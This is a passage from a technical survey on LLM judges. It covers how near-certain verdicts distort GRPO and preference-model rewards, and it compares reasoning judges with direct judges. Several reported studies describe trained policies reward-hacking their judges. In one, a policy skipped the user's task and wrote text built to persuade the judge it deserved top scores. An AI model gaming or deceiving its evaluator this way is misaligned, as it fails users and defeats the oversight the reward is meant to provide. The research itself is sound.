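Random sampling barely affected the accuracy of the models trained on 0/1 rewards, as one would expect if they put most of their probability on their first choice. It reduced the accuracy of the models trained on log probabilities by about a third or more. But the 0/1 models gave the correct answer a much lower log probability on average, because they were often confidently wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues infer that 0/1 training produces "sharper" probabilities.

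One proposed explanation is that the expected 0/1 reward is nearly the same whether the correct answer has a probability of 0.01 or almost zero. Raising that probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the expected 0/1 reward, but it adds 4.6 to a log-probability reward.

The last two columns also bear on the variance identity. The 32-trace figure averages the probability over traces before taking the logarithm. If the correct answer had the same probability after every trace, averaging would change nothing. It changes the figure by 0.03 for Qwen trained on log probabilities and by 1.17 for Qwen trained on 0/1 rewards. The probabilities must therefore vary much more between traces in the 0/1 model, as expected if its uncertainty has moved into the choice of trace.

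These results compare one reward with another, not a model before and after training. Training with 0/1 rewards improved Llama's one-trace figure from −4.92 to −2.77 but lowered Qwen's from −2.57 to −3.55, so it doesn't always make a model's probabilities worse. The experiments used small models on questions with definite answers, so how strongly the same training sharpens a judge remains unmeasured.

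### Could the judge simply be right?

A probability of 0.999 is appropriate if one answer contains a plain factual error and the judge has found it. Nearly every trace should then reach the same verdict and match the label, so both the within-trace and between-trace terms of the variance identity would be small. If the judge is actually in doubt and the verdict just copies the conclusion already written in the trace, only the within-trace term is small. Traces can also all agree on the wrong answer, so a researcher needs reliable labels as well as repeated traces.

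The certainty of the verdicts in *Cherry-pick Override* doesn't seem justified. If the lowest probability, 0.99998, were accurate, fewer than 0.01 errors would be expected in 279 verdicts, but at least 57 contradicted the dataset's labels. The labels are also uncertain, since two people who relabeled 20 of the claims agreed on only 10.

The paper also reports a result that doesn't depend on the labels. When gpt-oss-120b ran through a second provider with the same prompt and greedy decoding, the two providers returned the same verdict on only 217 of the 279 claims. This isn't an exact repeat, because the providers may run the model slightly differently, and only one of them supplied probabilities. Still, changing the provider altered 22% of the verdicts, although those probabilities gave any other verdict at most a one-in-50,000 chance. GPT-4o also reversed some verdicts when the researchers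 swapped two answers, as described in the previous section.

Correct verdicts don't always rest on good reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily reach the right one for a bad reason, so near-certainty after flawed reasoning isn't justified even when the verdict is correct.

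### Could the output format or greedy decoding explain it?

The format of a judge's answer can distort a probability reading. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked judges for a single character and compared the verdict letters' probabilities at the first token with the verdict in the text that followed. Three Qwen3 judges didn't begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Reading the first token anyway usually gave whichever answer came first in the prompt. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers reversed this reading 90% of the time, against 47.5% for the written verdicts. When a judge did open with a verdict letter, the text that followed reached the other verdict on up to 5.5% of pairs.

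A researcher can rule out a format problem by checking that the allowed verdicts hold nearly all the probability at the position being read. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before normalizing, so that alternative spellings are counted. It also examines a twenty-token limit like the one on the GPT-4o data. Such a limit omits little probability when the winner is nearly certain, since a winner with 0.99998 leaves at most 0.00002 for all other tokens together. The format may explain the strange competitors in the first *Cherry-pick Override* attempt, but it doesn't explain the second, where the probe read the right position and a label for mixed evidence was available.

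Greedy decoding is a weaker explanation. It makes the judge write one particular trace, which hides disagreement between traces, but it doesn't push p_z toward 0 or 1, provided the software reports the probabilities before applying the temperature. It could still exaggerate concentration if the greedy trace is more decisive than a typical one.

Sampling many traces for each pair and reading p_z after each one would show whether greedy decoding or copying makes the verdict nearly certain. If greedy decoding is responsible, many sampled traces would end at moderate values of p_z. If copying is responsible, the traces would end near 0 or 1, with some near 0 and others near 1 for the same pair when the judge is in doubt. Neither the 2025 comparison nor the repeat-run study *OSReward* did both the sampling and the readings.

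### Reading the probability partway through a trace

A researcher can also read the verdict probability before the trace is finished. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut a model's reasoning off at successive points, made it answer at once, and recorded the probability of each option. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, added a phrase introducing the final answer after every reasoning step and read the probability of the correct answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also collects an answer before any reasoning, as a baseline.

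If the verdict is simply copied from the written conclusion, the probability of the final verdict should stay moderate until the winner is stated in the trace, then jump. If the verdict forms gradually during the reasoning, its probability should climb over many steps. If the verdict is fixed before any reasoning is written, its probability should be near 1 from the start, and the trace can't be causing the concentration. GPT-4o's ranking verdicts may partly fit the last case, since they were already close to certain without an explanation.

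Models that answer questions vary in when they settle on an answer. Boppana and colleagues could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b early in the trace on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, answers the models were forced to give partway through the trace started near chance and improved gradually. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that a forecasting model had largely fixed its answer before it began to reason, and that the reasoning then sharpened the choice. In Garcia's math experiments, models settled on their answer early in less than 5% of cases. A judge might therefore decide at once when one answer contains an obvious error, but only while writing its reasoning when the choice depends on taste.

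*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* distinguishes the answer a model would give if stopped now from the one it would reach if it continued. The two are guaranteed to match only at the end of the trace, so an early forced answer may not predict the final verdict. A judge stopped after two sentences might assign A a probability of 0.95, even though 40% of possible continuations end in a verdict for B. To detect this, a researcher would have to resume the judge many times from those two sentences and count the verdicts for each answer.

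## What near-certain verdicts do to reward scores

A trainer who runs a reasoning judge once per answer usually gets a score close to 0 or 1, even when another run might have gone the other way. How much harm this does depends on how the trainer uses the score. A score that is wrong on single runs but right on average is *noisy*, and averaging more runs brings it closer to the truth. If the average is also wrong, the score is *biased*, and more runs only make the wrong value more precise.

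### Noise in the probability, bias in the log-odds

Suppose the trainer samples one trace at random and uses p_z as the reward. This reward is an unbiased estimate of p̄, because p̄ is defined as the average of p_z over traces. But it is very noisy when verdicts are concentrated, because nearly all of the judge's uncertainty then comes from which trace is sampled, by the variance identity in the previous section. With p̄ = 0.6, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

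The differences between answers are usually much smaller than that. For example, two explanations of why the sky is blue might beat the same reference answer with p̄ of 0.60 and 0.55. The true difference is 0.05, but the difference between two single-trace rewards has a standard deviation of 0.70. The trainer would need about 780 traces for each answer to estimate the true difference with a standard error of 0.025.

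Bias appears when the trainer applies a non-linear function to p_z. The log-odds are an obvious choice, because Bradley–Terry score gaps are log-odds. Here are three judges with the same p̄ of 0.6:

| Where the traces end | Log-odds of the average probability | Average of the traces' log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| all at 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| 0.99999 or 0.00001 | 0.41 | 2.30 |

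In the middle row, about 60% of the traces have log-odds of +6.9 and 40% have −6.9, which averages to 1.38. All three judges choose A equally often. The rewards differ only because the verdict token's probability is closer to 0 or 1 in the lower rows. That mostly reflects how predictable the verdict is once the trace has named a winner.

Log-odds rewards can rank answers wrongly when traces differ in saturation. Suppose answer X has a p̄ of 0.60 and its traces end at 0.999 or 0.001, while answer Y has a p̄ of 0.57 and its traces end at 0.99999 or 0.00001. X gets an average reward of 1.38 and Y gets 1.61, so training favours the answer that wins less often. If every trace were equally saturated, the log-odds would multiply all the rewards by a constant, which the trainer could divide out.

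The average reward can even have the wrong sign. If traces that favour A end with a probability of 0.99 for A (log-odds +4.6) and traces that favour B end with 0.0001 (−9.2), a judge that chooses A on 60% of its runs gives A an average reward of about −0.9. Running the judge more often doesn't fix this if the trainer takes the log-odds before averaging.

These differences in saturation are easy to miss on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, the near-certain gpt-oss-120b verdicts in *Cherry-pick Override* start at 10.8.

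### Eight equally good answers

GRPO compares answers within a group, so noise in the verdicts can create differences between equally good answers. Suppose the policy writes eight explanations, each with a p̄ of 0.6 against a fixed reference answer. If the judge returned p̄, every reward would be 0.6, every advantage would be zero and the policy wouldn't change.

A reasoning judge that runs once per answer instead returns eight values near 0 or 1. The most likely result is five wins and three losses (28% probability). The mean reward is then 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, so the winners get an advantage of +0.77 and the losers −1.29. The update makes five explanations more likely and three less likely, and the only difference between them is which traces the judge happened to sample. All eight verdicts agree in fewer than 2% of such groups, so nearly every group produces an update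 of this kind.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the general formula. If a fraction q of the group wins, the advantages are

win: √((1 − q)/q)  loss: −√(q/(1 − q))

and their average size is 2√(q(1 − q)). This peaks at 1 when half the group wins, and it falls to 0.98 at q = 0.6 and 0.44 at q = 0.95. When a program checks math answers, a half-and-half group is a problem of medium difficulty, which is where the policy has most to learn. With a reasoning judge, the same split can also mean that the judge is undecided. GRPO may therefore make its largest updates on the prompts where the verdicts are least reliable.

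If the policy improves until each answer has a p̄ of 0.95 against the same reference, all eight answers win in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). Every advantage in those groups is zero, so they provide no training signal. This happens even if the answers differ in quality, with p̄ ranging from, say, 0.93 to 0.97. In another 28% of groups, exactly one answer loses. It gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, although the loser may be no worse than the rest.

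Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured how little a policy learns from prompts where it nearly always wins. They trained a small reasoning model on math problems it already solved in more than 120 of 128 attempts. Its average score on five math tests rose from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on the same number of medium-difficulty problems raised it to 44.0%. A program checked the answers, so when every answer in a group passed, all of them were correct. But when a judge gives wins to all eight answers in a group, those answers may still differ in ways that matter to readers.

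Trainers can't recover the missing ranking by enlarging the advantages. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works out the effect of adding artificial zero-reward samples to a group in which every answer scored 1. The original answers then all get the same positive advantage, which grows with the number of zeros.

### What the noise costs in training

Equally good answers are equally likely to win, so the spurious updates should cancel out over many groups. If they do, the noise wastes compute but doesn't change what the policy eventually learns. The closest test of this comes from recommendation systems.

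In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer Reddit requests for films, books and music. Each request usually had replies from several people, who named different titles. The existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people at random and rewards the model's lists only for titles that person named. On the film data, this random choice accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, and all eight lists scored the same in 55% of the comparisons. Using everyone's replies cut the share of tied comparisons from 55% to 12%.

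When Li and colleagues instead averaged Rank-GRPO's advantages over everyone who had replied, recall (the share of people's suggestions that the model's list contained) improved by 0.93 percentage points within the same number of training steps. Their main method, which counts a title as correct if anyone named it, reached the old method's 2,000-step score in 25% to 53% of the steps. The final results differed less, so the noise here mainly slowed training. In seven pairs of runs that continued until neither method improved, the new method was never significantly behind, but its lead was often small.

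The comparison with judges isn't exact. Rank-GRPO scores all eight lists against the same person's reply, so the same standard applies to all of them. A judge that scores each answer separately generates a new trace every time, and each trace may emphasize a different criterion.

Li and colleagues also prove that averaging removes this kind of noise without changing the expected update, but only if the scale of the advantages doesn't depend on the group's own rewards. In GRPO it does, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose four of the eight answers have a p̄ of 0.6 and the other four have 0.4. With p̄ as the reward, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the better answers get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. With single verdicts near 0 or 1 as the reward, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the average advantage of a better answer is only about (0.6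 − 0.5)/0.5, or +0.2. The useful part of the update shrinks to a fifth because most of the standard deviation comes from noise.

The same factor appears in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which studies rewards that should be 0 or 1 but sometimes flip. If good answers wrongly receive 0 at a rate of ρ⁻ and bad answers wrongly receive 1 at a rate of ρ⁺, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is 0.2 when both rates are 0.4.

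They prove that training still improves on the starting model as long as the factor is positive, but settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would without flips, however long it runs. This is because flips weaken the reward but not the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the two balance closer to the starting model. According to their formula, a trainer could compensate by weakening the penalty, but that would also give the policy more room to exploit the judge's flaws. El Mansouri and colleagues instead estimated the flip rates and corrected for them, which raised accuracy with realistic reward models by up to 6.7 points on math and 1.5 on code.

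The correction requires examples with known right answers, which may not exist for explanations of the sky. It also treats flips as random, but if a judge consistently favors long answers, its errors don't cancel, however many groups the trainer runs.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a judge's inconsistency as random error in each reward and derives the probability that an answer's advantage has the correct sign, which determines the direction of the update. This is easy to work out for near-certain verdicts, because an answer gets a positive advantage whenever it wins and at least one other answer loses. In the group split between 0.6 and 0.4, the update therefore pushes a better answer in the right direction about 60% of the time.

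### Small differences among saturated scores

Even when all the verdicts in a group agree, GRPO can turn a negligible difference in scores into a large difference in advantage. Suppose all eight explanations win, seven with a probability of 0.9999 and one with 0.9998. The difference has no practical meaning and might come from slightly firmer wording in seven of the traces. But *ViRA* (2026) proves that if one of N otherwise equal answers scores lower by any amount, GRPO gives it an advantage of −√(N − 1) and gives the others 1/√(N − 1). For eight answers, these are −2.65 and +0.38, the same as if one answer had clearly lost.

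GRPO code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Li and colleagues used 0.0001, which shrinks the advantage in this example from −2.65 to −0.66. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the constant would hardly matter and the advantage would be −2.57.

When rewards are exactly 0 or 1, a group of eight with at least one win and one loss has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51, as Li and colleagues point out. Fractional rewards have no such limit. If one of 40 people named a title, and only one list in the group contained it, that single vote would count as much after the division as a title that all 40 had named. In one of Li and colleagues' runs with averaged rewards, training diverged after about 850 steps, although the same kind of reward worked well on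 another model once they controlled the length of the lists.

The same rescaling affects moderate scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In a diagnostic run with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the evaluator, dropping the division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards.

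Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the enlarged differences an "illusory advantage" and blame them for failures in training image generators. Their reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images. As training continued, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. They instead compared every pair of images in a group and used each image's share of wins as its reward. Each comparison gives a hard verdict, but in a group of eight images each reward averages seven verdicts, so it can still show degrees of preference.

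Several other papers reach similar conclusions about noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits each reward into true quality and random error, and shows that dividing by the rewards' standard deviation enlarges the error when the true differences are small. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers with a Bradley–Terry style reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that the division made training unstable when rewards bunched together but was harmless when they were well spread. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

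But dropping the division everywhere would make some training runs worse. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that the division speeds up learning on math problems, most clearly in the middle of training. *GDPO* (2026) describes runs that combined a reward for correct tool use with one for correct formatting. The model used the right format 76% of the time with the division and never without it. Li and colleagues also got better results with the division on their smallest model, even for averaged rewards. For judges, the division seems riskiest when the reward is a raw probability and every verdict in the group agrees.

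### Judges whose scores never vary

If a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, GRPO cancels that score when it subtracts the group mean. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for a judge whose score multiplies another reward.

They trained a "planner" model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model then used to solve a problem. Let q be the second model's success rate with the reasoning and q₀ its success rate without it. The expected reward was

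0.5 × q + 0.5 × s × (q − q₀)

where s is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. If s has the same value c for every answer in the group, this becomes 0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5c·q₀. The last term is the same for the whole group and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and (1 + c) only stretches the scale. The ranking then depends on q alone, so the judge contributes nothing to it.

This nearly happened in one of their experiments. When they prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score the reasoning against a rubric, 573 of 600 logged scores were exactly 1.0. The system trained with this judge solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% when trained with no quality score and 54.9% with a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from subtly flawed reasoning. The judge therefore brought no benefit and may have done slight harm.

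The Qwen judge saturated because it gave generous written scores, not because of verdict concentration. But the same algebra applies to verdict probabilities, and a group in which every response beats a weak reference produces the same constant. Generous scoring is common. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored answers marked as rejected only slightly below answers marked as chosen, and ties were frequent. Trainers can detect the problem by logging the share of groups in which every reward is equal, a statistic defined in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026).

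### Reward variance and learning speed

A judge can rank answers perfectly and still be a poor source of rewards if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for training that maximizes a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the spread of scores by the *reward variance*, the variance of the score over the answers that the policy is likely to write. They show that, however accurate the scores are, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. By that bound, cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes the minimum time ten times longer.

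They also tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained five other reward models on different mixes of data and made a sixth by compressing the stand-in's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate. Its scores had the lowest variance, 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. The policy improved significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate models.

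After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from so few reward models. Razin and colleagues also warn that in longer runs an inaccurate reward stops helping sooner and can eventually make the policy worse.

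These results might seem to favour concentrated verdicts, which are as spread out as rewards between 0 and 1 can be. But in the theorem, each answer has one fixed score. If the judge's score depends on a random trace, the variance that a trainer measures has two parts:

variance of the rewards = variance of p̄ between answers + average variance between traces of the same answer

If four answers have p̄ of 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, the variance of p̄ is 0.0125. With near-certain verdicts, the measured variance is about 0.25. Only 5% of that comes from differences between answers, and the rest is noise that can't help train the policy toward answers the judge prefers.

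*MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and it uses that variance as part of how it selects training prompts. The proof assumes that each answer has a fixed score. With a reasoning judge that runs once per answer, the same selection rule would also pick prompts on which the judge's verdict on the same answer changes from run to run.

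Razin and colleagues also prove that no reward model is best for every policy, because the same reward model can give well-spread scores to one policy's answers and tightly bunched scores to another's. Scores can also bunch together for a single policy during training. As its answers increasingly beat a fixed reference answer, their p̄ values move toward 1 and the useful part of the variance shrinks, whether or not the judge writes out its reasoning.

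### Labels for a preference model

The older route, in which the trainer fits a preference model to the judge's verdicts, handles noisy labels better. If t is the recorded label for a pair and Δ is the score gap, r_A − r_B, the usual loss is

loss = −t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(Δ))

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is σ(Δ) − t, where t is the label. The loss is therefore lowest where Δ equals the log-odds of the label, which is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 6.9 for 0.999. With a hard label of 1, the gap keeps growing until training ends or some form of regularization stops it.

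A single near-certain label is therefore a bad target for an undecided pair. But if the preference model can't distinguish between similar pairs, the best common gap for them depends only on their average label, because the loss is linear in t. Suppose the judge samples its traces and would choose A with probability 0.6 on each of 100 similar pairs. It returns about 60 labels for A and 40 for B, and the best gap is about 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.2. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.06.

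The result is the same whether the trainer records these verdicts as 1 and 0 or as 0.999 and 0.001. The log-odds reward was biased because the trainer took the log-odds of each verdict before averaging. Here, fitting the model averages the labels first, and the gap corresponds to the log-odds of that average.

The averaging can fail if the preference model is large enough, or trains for long enough, to memorize individual pairs. The model can then fit a gap near +6.9 for one pair and −6.9 for an almost identical one. Averaging also doesn't remove the judge's systematic preferences, because they appear in the average label too.

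Greedy decoding also prevents the averaging, because it gives each pair one fixed trace instead of a randomly sampled one. If those traces favour A on all 100 pairs, every label is near 1, and the best gap is 6.9 or more instead of 0.41. In practice, small differences in wording may change the greedy verdict, so the labels might not be unanimous. Even then, their average has no fixed relation to p̄, and running the judge again on the same pairs would mostly return the same labels. A later section covers a related choice between soft and hard labels in Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI paper.

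Overly large score gaps may not show up in every test of a preference model. Choosing the best of several answers requires only the right ranking, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares two Bradley–Terry reward models, labelled "BT" and "BT(Hard)", which did about equally well at picking the best of several answers. When the researchers used them to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy trained on "BT(Hard)" quickly got worse as it exploited flaws in the reward. If "Hard" refers to hard labels, as the name suggests, this is what one would expect from exaggerated score gaps, though the comparison doesn't isolate them as the cause.

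## Policies trained against reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that policies trained on reasoning judges did far better on the paper's measure than policies trained on direct judges, although largely because the policies trained on reasoning judges had learned to deceive judges. If verdict concentration badly damages rewards, those policies should have done worse.

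### The main comparison

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting as a fixed standard for comparing judges. It scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, and later used gpt-oss-120b again to evaluate the policies. A policy therefore succeeds in this study if gpt-oss-120b rates its answers highly, regardless of how people would rate them.

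The direct judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only the final scores. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's traces as well as its scores, a step called distillation. They then went through GRPO, where a judge that gave a score of ŝ when the reference score was s earned

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A judge whose score was off by three points still received a reward of 0.89. But spreading its verdict over several scores could never raise its expected reward above that of the best single score, so this training did not reward uncertainty either. The GRPO stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

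The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, which is the probability-weighted average of the scores from 0 to 9. A judge that would give 7.4 without reasoning might give 7.001 after writing a trace that concludes the answer deserves a 7.

Every policy trained on a direct judge ended in severe *reward hacking*, raising its reward by exploiting the judge's errors. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger direct judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalizing movement away from the starting model did not prevent the hacking at any of the four strengths tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

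Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges eventually received very high scores from both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But policies trained on the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still declined, though less severely than those trained on the direct judge of the same size.

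The researchers read about 100 outputs from one of the successful Llama policies to see what had changed. The policy consistently avoided the user's task and instead wrote text meant to convince a judge that its response deserved a high score. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2 with one from a baseline model. This policy scored 89.6% there, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies built on the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

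### What made the reasoning judges effective

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training and inputs to find what caused the difference. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | fell after an early peak |
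| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell after an early peak |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | similar hacking to direct judges |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort (43 tokens) | 79.9 | more severe hacking than at medium effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort (200 tokens) | 86.0 | better, but below high effort on average |
| Reasoning, 8B, high effort (982 tokens) | 89.3 | rose to a very high level |
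| Reasoning, 4B, high effort | 85.9 | rose to a very high level |

Agreement with the reference judge doesn't explain these results. The direct judge with rubrics, which gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but policies trained against it still hacked the reward. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less than either version of the 14-billion-parameter direct judge did, but gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained against the reasoning judge far higher.

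Having a judge write out its reasoning was not enough to prevent reward hacking. Without distillation, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge lost less than one point of agreement, but policies trained against it hacked the reward much as those trained against direct judges did. Policies trained against an untuned Qwen3-4B reasoning judge also earned rapidly rising rewards from it but improved little when gpt-oss-120b scored them. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential. One possible reason is that a judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also pick up its blind spots, so a policy that learns to deceive one can deceive both.

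The results on reasoning effort are more informative about verdict concentration. The policies trained against the high-effort judge were the best, but they should have been the worst if longer traces produced more concentrated verdicts and concentration were the main weakness. *RRC* (2026), which builds rewards from rankings, likewise reports better reinforcement learning results when generative judges use more computation. But even the 43-token traces may have been long enough to concentrate the verdict, as a brief explanation was for GPT-4o in the 2025 comparison. The three effort levels may therefore have differed little in concentration.

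### Pairwise judges and hard verdicts

Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to pick the better of two answers. The reasoning version matched gpt-oss-120b's choice on 94.8% of pairs and the direct version on 90.0%. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its GRPO group that it beat. A group of eight answers requires at least 28 comparisons, while a scoring judge would need only eight scores. Training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so the researchers ran only a small experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy.

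As before, the policy trained on the direct judge hacked the reward, while the one trained on the reasoning judge got high scores from gpt-oss-120b by deceptive means. The second policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts on Arena-Hard-V2, close to o3 on both.

These rewards counted only the winner of each comparison, treating every verdict as fully concentrated. Optimization against the reasoning judge was still highly effective, but averaging over seven opponents made the rewards graded, as in *Pref-GRPO*.

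A reasoning judge can optimize a policy effectively however concentrated its verdicts are, and its vulnerability to deception can matter much more than that concentration. But the study doesn't show that concentration is harmless. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the spread of the verdict probabilities or vary it while keeping the judge the same. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, since only the reasoning judges went through distillation and GRPO. A reasoning judge with less concentrated verdicts might have trained its policies faster, or made deception easier for them to learn.

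### A later comparison that favours direct judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published seven months later, reported the opposite ranking. As described earlier, its reasoning judges were more accurate than its direct judges on fixed pairs of stories, but policies trained against the direct judges usually wrote better stories.

The training method was online DPO (direct preference optimization). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge ran once in each order, and the trainer discarded the pair if the two runs chose different stories. If a judge has no position bias and would choose story A on 60% of its runs, this rule discards 48% of such pairs. Of the pairs it keeps, 69% favour A. The trainer again used hard verdicts, so the exaggerated log-odds described in the previous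 section did not affect training.

A separate reference judge compared the stories from different policies, and the researchers converted its verdicts to Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. These are the differences between the highest ratings that the policies reached:

| Policy size | Judge size | Direct minus reasoning (Elo) | 95% interval |
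|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained against direct judges did better than those trained against reasoning judges in seven of the eight settings, and averaged 126 points higher across all eight. They also lost fewer points between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the policies.

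In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from the reference judge fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from its own judge rose. A judge stopped after 250 training steps produced a stronger policy than one stopped after 300, despite its lower accuracy (79.2% versus 82.3%). Reinforcement learning may have narrowed the judge's range of criteria in those last 50 steps, as Hong and colleagues describe, but the experiment didn't measure this.

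The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The reasoning judges in *Scaling Laws* learned through GRPO alone, without distilled traces from the reference judge, and this training method also led to reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The winning judges in each study also worked the same way as its reference judge. gpt-oss-120b reasons before it scores, while the reference judge for the stories gives its verdict directly. Each reference judge may have favoured policies trained by judges that shared its preferences.

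*Scaling Laws* itself raises this possibility and includes a small check with another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave its verdicts without reasoning. It preferred the stories from direct-judge policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from an even split. High ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct-judge policy at its peak began with the same line.

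### The same judge with less reasoning

A cleaner test would keep the judge's weights fixed and change only how much it reasons. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came close in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on math problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The researchers had the correct answers, which the judge didn't see, so they could tell when its verdicts became less accurate.

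Kenton and colleagues made a weaker version of the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to exploit this version faster. Both versions had the same weights, so differences in judge training can't explain the result. But the weaker version could still write a short explanation, so it wasn't quite a direct judge, and they didn't report how concentrated either version's verdicts were.

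The policy soon learned to hack the judge, even when the judge used full reasoning. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell from a peak of 72.6%, compared with a peak of 77.3% when training on the correct answers. The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster hacking than showing it one. Debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticizes each solution before the judge decides, raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that level for much longer.

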